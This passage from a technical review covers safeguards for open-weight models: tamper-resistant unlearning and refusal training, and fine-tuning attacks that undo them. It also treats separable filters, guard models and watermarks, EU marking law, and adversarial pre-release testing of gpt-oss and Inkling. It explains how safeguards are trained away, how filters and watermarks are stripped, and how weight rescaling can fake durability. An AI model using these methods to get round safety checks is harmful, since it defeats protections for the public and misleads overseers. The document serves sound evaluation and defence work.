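TAR helped much less with refusals. After fine-tuning, attacks got harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

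TAR also requires a lot of computation, because each update includes a simulated attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, describes a method that requires much less computation than TAR and has similar reported robustness. This method trains the model so that small changes to its weights have little effect.

### Adding noise to the internal signals

Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to deprive harmful training of anything to build on. Rosati and colleagues train the model to minimise:

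loss on harmless text + α × (distance between the hidden states on harmful text and random noise) − β × (loss on harmful text)

The minus sign means the model gets worse at predicting harmful text. The noise term applies at every layer because raising the loss alone mostly changed the last few layers and left the signals in earlier layers intact.

The reasoning comes from information theory. If X is the harmful input, Z the hidden states and Y the output, then the mutual information I(Y; X) ≤ I(Z; X). The output can't depend on the input more than the hidden states do, so a model whose hidden states are pure noise can't produce a useful answer. This protection lasts only while the weights stay the same. An attacker changes the weights, and because the input still enters at the first layer, further training could make the hidden states depend on it again.

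Rosati and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-chat with a classifier that scores the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples at the lowest of three learning rates, the ordinary model scored 0.74 and the defended one 0.12. The defense reduced the model's MMLU score only from 46% to 45%, and the model learned harmless writing tasks as well as before.

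One of their control experiments suggests that the method wasn't working by removing knowledge. They gave the same harmful training to a network with random weights, which knew nothing at all, and it scored 0.86. The defended model was therefore harder to train than a blank one, so its resistance must have come from something that impeded training. (The score also says little about usefulness, since a blank network can hardly have become a competent adviser after 10,000 examples.)

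Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks could still defeat their defence. It carried over to types of harm they had left out when building it, but only when the examples came from the same dataset. Training the model on a different set of harmful questions could break it.

### Weakening the gradients

Gradient-sealed unlearning, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, acts on the gates in a model's MLPs. A gate takes an input u and passes it through a function called SiLU, which is close to zero when u is very negative. During fine-tuning, the gradient for the gate's weights is:

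gradient = c × SiLU′(u) × h

Here h is the signal entering the MLP, c depends on the rest of the network, and SiLU′(u) is the slope of SiLU at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, but its size is about 0.027 at u = −5 and 0.0004 at u = −10. Training on text that gives a gate a very negative input therefore barely changes that gate's weights.

The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on some of the forbidden material and finds the gates whose inputs rise most. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains them to keep those inputs below a negative threshold on forbidden text. The same training suppresses forbidden answers and preserves ordinary performance.

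Li and colleagues tested whether these gates matter by blocking learning in the most affected 10% of gates in each layer of a small model. This reduced the forbidden material the model learned by 24%, more than blocking random gates did. The model still learned about three quarters of it by other routes. The finished defence reduced the average slope at the chosen gates by only about 24% on forbidden text, so "sealed" overstates the effect.

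All the defended models kept at least 95% of their ordinary performance. After 125 updates of harmful training, the defended Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on hazardous biology, compared with 65.4% without a defence and 34.8% with ordinary RMU. Łucki and colleagues had restored an RMU-treated version of the same model to 61.6% with brief training, so this attack, which lasted only 150 updates, was probably too gentle to separate durable methods from fragile ones.

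Li and colleagues also tried to stop models from learning facts about invented authors. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from a short opening. The defence helped on a small model but failed on two larger ones, so it is not yet much use to developers. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the highest score an attacker reached while keeping the model useful fell from 50% to 28%. On Qwen3.5-9B, the score was 98% with or without the defence when the attacker's examples differed from the developer's. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 86% with the defence and 54% without.

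Tests of whether defended models can still learn harmless material are also limited. Li and colleagues fine-tuned defended and undefended models on economics and found that both ended with almost the same loss. But economics is far from the forbidden material, so this result doesn't show whether a model defended against hazardous biology could still learn the ordinary biology a vaccine researcher would need.

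### How small changes overturned the durability claims

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first posted in December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise on the models that the defences' developers had published, mostly using the kinds of attack that each defence was meant to withstand.

| Change to the test | RepNoise | TAR (hazardous biology) |
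|---|---|---|
| Five runs with the training data in random order | At two of the three learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model | The worst run passed 60% in all three attacks they repeated |
| A widely used training program instead of the original one | About as harmful as the undefended model | Attacks succeeded more reliably |
| Training data unrelated to the harm | 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour | Text that the model was meant to remember restored most of the score |

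They also tested an early version of TAR without further training. It had scored about 25% on hazardous biology questions, no better than guessing. When they put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

The original results were not wrong. Qi and colleagues could reproduce the published figures, which fell within the range of their repeated runs. The trouble is that an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best result. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

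1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If each run of an attack has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds is 89%. Averaging results over many attacks hides this risk, because one complete success among many failures barely changes the average. Qi and colleagues examined a version of the paper on TAR, a method for making safeguards resist fine-tuning. Of the 28 attacks in that version, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had already reported that it was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

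Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason for TAR's earlier good results. Attacks on the TAR model often began with a sudden rise in the loss, which seems to have damaged the model before it could relearn anything. A small change that steadied the start of training avoided this. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their resistance loss so that the defence would last beyond the first steps of an attack, but it apparently still depended on them.

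A defence trained and tested against a fixed list of attacks may be overfitted to those attacks. Qi and colleagues recommend that claims about models be as specific as the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 label, for example, certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison makes the models seem more secure than they are, because a burglar has limited time with the safe, while someone who has downloaded a model can keep trying in private.

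### Independent tests in 2026

For each combination of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues usually tried 40 configurations and reported the most harmful one that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on how far it complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it was.

All 21 models in the main test, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. The refusal version of TAR did best among the defended models, lowering the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76. But that model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and most of the rest came from wrong answers.

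They then applied seven defences to each of three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while preserving ordinary ability. Two defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, yet the models were still highly harmful after tampering.

The defences were more useful against a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. With settings tuned by Hossain and colleagues, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. It reduced the score of a Llama model much less. Such defences might help a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service and doesn't want to weaken its refusals by accident.

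These tests cover refusals, so they don't directly measure how well a defence protects hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues reviewed tests of both kinds of protection. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples or steps, but in other researchers' tests the best methods last only several hundred steps. The longest-lasting ones also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

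Work published later in 2026 has improved the rankings more than the absolute level of protection. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes each table of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. In a small relearning test, its best version stayed close to a model that had never seen the forgotten material, but the attack used only a tenth of that material. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also tests only one attack, which deliberately uses little compute, and states that a stronger one would recover more from every model. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) trained for longer and found that the knowledge eventually returned with every method it tested.

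An attacker may not need to train the model at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that changing prompts or internal signals can take far fewer resources than fine-tuning, so attackers could still use these methods even if a defence fully resisted fine-tuning.

### What several hundred steps cost

A step can involve more or less text, so it helps to convert steps into tokens. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, each step used 30,000 tokens. At that rate, the costs for their 6.9-billion-parameter model would be:

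| Training | Tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, a generous reading of "several hundred" | 15 million | 0.003% |
| 10,000 steps, which the filtered models withstood | 300 million | 0.05% |
| Pretraining a new model | 550 billion | 100% |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 500 steps would need about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in under half an hour. Casper and colleagues note that even for models that resist thousands of steps, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how difficult it is.

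A developer can also increase the number of training steps needed to undo suppression without making the model any safer. For example, the developer could replace a weight w with v ÷ 100, where v is a new stored number 100 times as large, and the model would behave the same. But the gradient for v is 100 times smaller, and each change in v has only a hundredth of the effect on w. Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, w therefore moves 10,000 times more slowly. An attacker who notices the rescaling can reverse it with almost no computation.

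In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues changed how an unfiltered model's weights were expressed, which made it appear about as resistant to tampering as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that defences that work by slowing training have fundamental limits, and describes cryptographic methods and changes to the architecture as more promising.

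### When suppression would be as good as absence

The comparison that tests for erasure, with a similar model that never learned the capability, also works for these defences. It can take the form of a ratio:

recovery ratio = lowest cost of restoring the capability to the defended model ÷ lowest cost of teaching it to the model that never had it

Independent testers should look for the easiest attack on each model. If the ratio were close to 1, and training on unrelated text did not restore the suppressed capability, a developer could reasonably treat that capability as absent. The defended model would also have to keep nearly all its ordinary ability, since a developer could otherwise pass the test by ruining the model.

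Current defences appear to be far from a ratio of 1. Suppression has withstood several hundred steps of further training, compared with more than 10,000 for filtered models, which gives a ratio below about 0.05. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different models and subjects, and the filtered models' resistance is disputed. If those models turn out to be easy to teach, the ratio will rise even if no defence has improved. A ratio of 1 would therefore show that suppressing a capability protects as well as never training it in, but both protections could still be weak.

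Lee and colleagues have come closest to making suppression survive further training, with a method that partly overwrites a model's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation. They score robustness on a scale from 0, for ordinary unlearning, to 1, for filtering the data and retraining. In their language experiment, on a model with 100 million parameters, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation used, so no setting gave most of the protection for little computation.

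Defences that need less compute have been tested on larger models, but these are still much smaller than the ones developers now publish. The largest model that Rosati and colleagues defended with RepNoise had 13 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

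## Filters, guard models and watermarks shipped beside the weights

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard inseparable from the model. A simpler approach is to leave the weights unchanged and publish a separate safety component with them, such as a filter that checks each image or a program that marks each recording as artificial. The developer adds a component rather than withholding one, and the user decides whether to run it.

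### Why separability works against the safeguard

If part of a system is separable, the rest still works without it. This lets a developer remove a dangerous part, but it also lets a user remove a safeguard. The arrows below show how data moves through two incomplete systems.

| Missing part | Path of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice encoder, withheld by the developer | recording → (missing) → backbone → decoder | The model can't copy the voice |
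| Image filter, left out by the user | prompt → image generator → (missing) | The user gets the picture, unchecked |

The backbone can't use a recording that the voice encoder hasn't converted. A filter, by contrast, takes in a picture and passes on a picture, so the rest of the system fits together without it. The same is true of a guard model, which reads text and lets it through, and of a program that adds a watermark to finished sound. If G is the generator and F the filter:

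with the filter: image = F(G(prompt))

without it: image = G(prompt)

The main model's weights contain everything that was expensive to train. Running the model without its filter, guard model or watermark takes no data, no training and hardly any skill, so recovering the unrestricted model costs almost nothing.

### The filter that came with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, came with a filter called the safety checker. The image encoder CLIP turned each finished picture into an embedding. The filter compared this with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts and replaced the picture with a black square if any of them matched closely enough:

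block the picture if similarity(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any i

Here e is the picture's embedding, cᵢ is the embedding of a forbidden concept and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept.

The Stable Diffusion release didn't explain which concepts its safety filter covered. Rando, Paleka and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), and found that it was meant to block sexual content but did not check for violence or gore. They could also easily generate disturbing pictures with the filter running.

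Keeping the contents of such a filter secret was a poor choice. Anyone who wants forbidden pictures can leave the filter out without understanding it, so the secrecy mainly affects people who keep it on. For example, a company making a children's drawing app might have wrongly assumed that the filter caught violent pictures. Rando and colleagues recommend that developers fully document such measures so that others can improve them.

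### Guard models

A guard model does a similar job for text. It is usually a language model fine-tuned to classify requests and answers, so unlike a list of forbidden concepts, it can take context into account. Three well-known guard models are themselves open-weight.

| Guard model | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | A request or an answer | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the kind of harm |
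| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | A request or an answer, which one version checks as the model writes it | "Safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) | Content and a written policy that the user supplies | A judgement under that policy, with reasons |

The written policy makes gpt-oss-safeguard easier to adapt, because developers can write their own rules without retraining the model. A forum for nurses, for example, needs different rules about drugs than a game for teenagers.

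Even honest users have reasons to switch a guard model off. It uses memory and slows answers, and most of its warnings may be wrong. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the guard catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 9,990, so 91% of its warnings are mistakes. A business that loses customers over those mistakes may disable it or raise its threshold until the guard catches very little.

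Tse and colleagues accept that anyone with the weights can trivially disable a guard model. They still recommend shipping one, because it helps prevent accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives other developers a starting point for their own safety systems.

### Watermarks that a program adds

A watermark is a pattern that people don't notice but a detector can find. A program can add one to a finished image or recording. Finished text has little room for a hidden pattern, so the program usually influences the choice of words instead. In a common design, the program uses a secret key to label part of the vocabulary "green" before each token and makes those tokens somewhat more likely. The detector then counts the green tokens in the text.

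If the key makes a quarter of the vocabulary green, about a quarter of the tokens in unmarked text will be green by chance. For a text of T tokens, of which g are green, the detector computes:

z = (g − 0.25T) ÷ √(0.1875T)

Short texts are hard to watermark reliably. A marked text of 200 tokens, 80 of them green, gives z = 4.9, which fewer than one in 100,000 unmarked texts of that length would reach. A 50-token text with the same share of green tokens gives z = 2.4, which about one in 70 unmarked texts of that length would reach.

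A watermark that uses a key when picking tokens works well for a hosted model, because the company runs the program that picks them. Users of an open-weight model run that program themselves and can pick tokens without the key. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that watermarks of this kind don't apply to open models.

Kyutai shipped its TTS 1.6B speech model without a watermark. The reasons Kyutai gives in the model's documentation are that users of an open model can easily deactivate a watermark and that, in early experiments, none of the watermarks in existing text-to-speech systems survived compression by Mimi, Kyutai's codec.

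The compression result isn't surprising. With 32 codes per frame, Mimi represents a second of speech in about 4.4 kilobits, compared with 384 kilobits for the raw sound. A codec that discards nearly 99% of the data has to keep mainly what listeners can hear, so it is likely to lose a watermark designed to be inaudible.

Compression is also a wider problem than deactivation because it acts on the sound itself. It would affect recordings from a hosted service just as much, and an honest user might erase a watermark by accident. But Kyutai's experiments were early, and a watermark designed to survive such codecs might do better.

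Kyutai withheld the voice encoder instead of relying on a watermark. That seems the better choice against telephone fraud, because a watermark only helps if somebody checks the recording, and a person who gets a call from a cloned voice is unlikely to run a detector.

### Watermarks built into the weights

A developer can stop users from simply skipping the watermark by training the model to produce it. *Stable Signature*, a method for image generators like Stable Diffusion, puts the watermark in the image decoder. *The Stable Signature* (2023) describes the training as follows:

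1. Choose a message m, a fixed string of bits.
2. Encode a training picture into codes z.
3. Decode them with the new decoder: x′ = D(z).
4. Have a separate network, the extractor, read a message m′ from x′.
5. Adjust the decoder so that m′ matches m and x′ looks like the original decoder's picture.

This takes 100 steps of four pictures each, or about a minute on one chip. Every picture from the new decoder then carries the message, whatever software the user runs.

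However, *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) reports that others can remove the watermark from the model. This is unsurprising, since adding it takes a minute and changes one small part of the model. The watermark also works only if people use the marked decoder. If the developer has already published an unmarked decoder that accepts the same codes, anyone can avoid the watermark by continuing to use that one.

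The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes the main purpose of *Stable Signature* as tracing images to the model that made them and protecting the owner's rights. A watermark can do some of this even if determined people remove it, so it may be unfair to judge *Stable Signature* only by whether it stops an adversary.

Language models have no separate decoder of this kind, so the watermark has to go into weights that also do other work. One method, GaussMark, adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of them. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, explain how a detector finds the effect in a piece of text. It computes the gradient of the text's log probability for those weights in the original model, and compares it with the noise:

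score = (noise · gradient) ÷ (σ × length of the gradient)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For text unrelated to the noise, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 2.33 1% of the time. Text from the marked model tends to score higher because the noise made that text more probable.

More noise makes the watermark easier to detect but can make the writing worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore start with a little noise and train the model to raise its own detection score while keeping its writing close to good human text or a stronger model's output. This improved detection at the same writing quality on two open-weight models.

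The detector needs the original, unmarked weights, so a developer who published the detector in full would also publish a model without the watermark. To keep the watermark useful, the developer has to withhold those weights and run the detector as a service.

### How long built-in watermarks last

People often modify open models, which can damage a watermark even if nobody is trying to remove it. Gloaguen and colleagues tested watermarked language models against four common changes: storing the weights in fewer bits, setting some weights to zero, merging the model with another one, and fine-tuning. Most watermarks survived some of these changes, but none survived all of them. One method, Unremovable, puts its watermark in an extra layer that popular models don't have. A user can disable that layer, just as they can disable a separate safeguard.

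Newer methods have made progress against particular changes. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that its watermark, and the older ones it was compared with, remained easy to detect when the weights were stored in 4 or 8 bits. It also notes that after a model is trained on instructions, a watermark can stay strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, which is a serious gap for a chatbot. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a method for withstanding merging, which had damaged earlier watermarks surprisingly badly. Zhao and colleagues' watermark withstood the text edits and weight changes they tried.

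These results are more encouraging for honest use than for deliberate removal. Refusal safeguards also looked durable until other researchers varied the attacks, and there is little reason to expect watermarks to hold up better. But a watermark that survives ordinary modification would still label the output of many people who aren't trying to hide that it came from a model.

### How often users leave these parts out

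Showing that people can remove these safeguards is much easier than counting how often they do. The number of modified models gives some idea of how often a safeguard could be lost. Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads, as evidence that people commonly share edited versions. Tse and colleagues say that conditions of use often disappear when people upload modified models. Neither point establishes what share of users drop a filter or guard model.

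Researchers could test public applications to estimate how often these safeguards are missing. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) similarly surveys watermarks and labels in text-to-image systems. A survey of public services would miss private copies, where deliberate misuse is most likely. It would also have to distinguish developers who switched a safeguard off from those who never installed it.

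### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark artificial text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

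The law firm William Fry points out that open-source systems have no general exemption from Article 50. But Paul Weiss notes that the article applies to AI systems rather than models, and a file of weights on its own is a model. This distinction largely determines who has to add the watermark.

| Situation | Duty to mark the output |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes only a model's weights | Not directly, though the Commission encourages marking at the model level |
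| The same developer offers a public website that generates images | Yes |
| A company builds a voice app on somebody else's open model | Yes, even if the app does nothing else |
| A programmer uses an open model to write source code | No, because source code is exempt |

Conventus Law warns that a company that substantially fine-tunes a model may also become the provider of a general-purpose model and so fall under separate, heavier rules.

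Signing the European Commission's voluntary code of practice gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that images, audio and video generally need both an invisible watermark and digitally signed metadata recording where the file came from. Signatories also have to provide a detector and forbid users from removing the marks. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that texts under 200 tokens are exempt from watermarking too.

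The first draft of the code proposed a stricter standard for developers of open-weight models, suggesting that they build marks into the weights during training, according to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025). The final code only recommends a built-in watermark, as PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains. This is sensible while such watermarks remain fragile, but it leaves much of the marking to companies that build on the model. Gleiss Lutz notes that these companies remain responsible even if they rely on a model developer's watermark.

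A company that runs an open model on its own servers can use an ordinary watermarking program, because its customers don't control the code. Watermarking is harder to protect in an app that runs the model on a customer's computer. Common EU technical standards for marking were also still in preparation when the EU AI Act's content-marking obligation took effect in December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

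### Why developers should ship them anyway

Most people who download a model aren't trying to misuse it. A teacher who sets up an image generator for a class would probably want a filter but is unlikely to build one. If the filter is on by default, the teacher gets its protection without having to know it exists.

Businesses also have legal reasons to want filters and watermarks shipped with a model. A small company that builds a voice app now needs a watermark and a detector, and the developer of the speech model is often better placed to supply them. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* points developers to a ready-made watermarking tool. On the day the marking deadline passed, the EU banned the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to 凤凰网. The ban gives companies that host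 image generators a strong reason to run a filter.

Hosting can also make an optional safeguard effective. Many people use open models through a service that runs the weights for them, and they can't switch off a guard model that the service runs. If the developer publishes a recommended guard model with test results and a suggested threshold, hosting services have a common standard to adopt, and customers and regulators can ask why a service falls short of it. The developer should also publish results for the model without the guard, since an adversary will use that version.

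## How to test a release as an adversary could modify it

An adversary who downloads a model can leave out its guard model, train away its refusals, teach it more about a dangerous subject, or attach a part that the developer withheld. Testing only the files that a developer plans to publish therefore reveals little about the worst outcome of publishing them. The developer has to build the modified versions before release and measure what they can do:

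1. Name the capability and the threat, such as a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and decide what score would count as dangerous.
2. Measure the model as released.
3. Measure a version trained not to refuse.
4. Measure a version that has also had further training in the dangerous subject.
5. Run the same tests on the best models that are already public.
6. If the release lacks a component, attach the best public substitute and measure again.

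The version without refusals shows what the model can already do, and the version with further training shows what someone with data, money and expertise could add. The tester should keep both versions private. OpenAI, for example, described its modified versions of gpt-oss only in outline and did not publish them.

Few developers report tests like these. Casper and colleagues, writing before the release of Inkling, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes such testing as uncommon, and says that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate a modified model's worst behaviour.

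### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a model on hazardous tasks and gets these invented results:

| Measurement | Score |
|---|---|
| The model as released | 5% |
| The same model without refusals | 62% |
| The best existing open model, also without refusals | 58% |
| The score the developer considers dangerous | 70% |

The developer can then calculate three differences:

suppression = 62 − 5 = 57 points

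added risk = 62 − 58 = 4 points

remaining margin = 70 − 62 = 8 points

The 57 points measure capability that the refusals hide but an adversary can easily recover, so they shouldn't count as protection. The 4 points measure the capability that the release adds beyond what people can already download. The 8 points measure how far the model is below the danger threshold.

Further training in the subject might raise the model's score from 62% to 68%, which would reduce the margin to 2 points. An adversary could train the existing model too, so the added risk would not necessarily rise to 10 points. If the same training raised that model's score from 58% to 65%, the added risk would be 3 points.

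Differences this small could be due to chance. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 62% is about 9.5 points in each direction, so the true score could be above the threshold. Telling 62% from 58% with the same confidence would take about 1,150 questions per model, or fewer if both models answered the same ones. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are much shorter.

### What tampering reveals that prompting misses

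In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared searching for prompts that get past a model's safeguards with tampering, which means changing the model's weights or internal signals. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, saving versions at different stages, and tested 65 models in all. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

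The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 25%.

| Version | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting, which redirects the model's internal states on hazardous text, had the best balance of forgetting and general ability. The best prompt recovered 2 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed, while tampering recovered 40. A tester who used only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was almost gone.

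The fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. Some of the examples were biology papers, which may have taught the models a little, but so few could hardly have taught them the whole subject. TAR was the only method that mostly resisted the fine-tuning, but its models could barely hold a conversation, scoring 1.2 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for the original model.

Che and colleagues also found that the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and on 60 when they used private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Fine-tuning therefore usually reveals at least as much as clever prompting could, which makes it useful for testing closed models as well. This isn't guaranteed, and prompts did slightly better than tampering on the original model, so a careful tester should use both. All 65 models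 came from a single model with 8 billion parameters, and others may behave differently.

### How the safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger a model's safeguards hide, using two quantities:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests answered

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − the same with safeguards

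The evaluation measured accuracy on WMDP and used a separate set of openly dangerous requests to measure how often the model complied. In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified models answered up to 95%.

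As an illustration, suppose both models answer 5% of dangerous requests with safeguards and 95% without:

| Model | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With the safeguards on, the two models look almost equally harmless, so a developer who tested only the released versions could publish larger and larger models without seeing the risk rise. With the safeguards off, the raw scores understate the difference between the models, because WMDP is multiple choice and guessing inflates the smaller model's score more. On a scale where guessing earns 0% and a perfect score is 100%, accuracy doubles from 40% to 80%.

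Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but two model families are not enough to establish a general rule. Multiplying the two numbers may also overstate the danger, because WMDP questions are harmless in themselves and a model that answers them well may still give poor help with a real attack.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

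The most detailed published test of this kind is OpenAI's. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played that attacker, using OpenAI's internal training system to make a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused. They then made two more versions, one trained further in biology and the other in cybersecurity.

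Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Nobody can test that directly without creating the threat, so OpenAI used questions about the steps where people tend to get stuck. The table compares the biology version with human experts.

| Test | Human score for comparison | Biology version of gpt-oss |
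|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about making a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (80th-percentile expert) and 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) and 54% (the threshold) | Below both |
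| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The released model scored about 0% on the long written questions because it refused them, while the modified model outscored the experts. This gap is the study's clearest measurement of suppression, and anyone who tested only the released model would have missed it.

Whether gpt-oss counted as dangerous depended heavily on one test, ProtocolQA. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its *gpt oss methodology review* (2025) that this was the only one of four biology tests on which the baseline had not already been exceeded. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 50% could be off by about 9 points in either direction. Outside reviewers asked for more checks, and OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench. Its questions come from 52 procedures that scientists had used and that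 aren't online, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations. It rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its danger thresholds. The reviewers argued that the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, and OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. A flawed test can be the best one available, but its flaws are a reason to want a wide margin before relying on it.

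Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High threshold. They used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher on practical knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below the threshold too, if its judgement of o3 was right.

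Wallace and colleagues then compared the biology version with other open models to estimate the added risk. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the biology version scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open model came close to the biology version's score. The researchers had not given those models the same further training, so the true difference was probably smaller than the measured one.

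The study also casts some doubt on how much OpenAI's data filtering achieved. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. A tester should therefore measure what a filter removed instead of assuming that it worked. The result isn't evidence against filtering in general, because halving the data is much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

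gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there was no suppression to undo. Further training on 264 practice challenges improved its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it 3 points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that with 367 attempts per challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code in private could make that many attempts, but one who made them against a live system would probably be noticed.

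### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, mainly to see whether the release would add risk beyond existing open models. Its internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, cyberattack skills and general misuse. Other tests covered 17 languages and harmful requests made through images and sound.

Four outside organisations also had early access. FAR.AI tested weapons knowledge and cybersecurity, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the models treat vulnerable users. None found a capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow.

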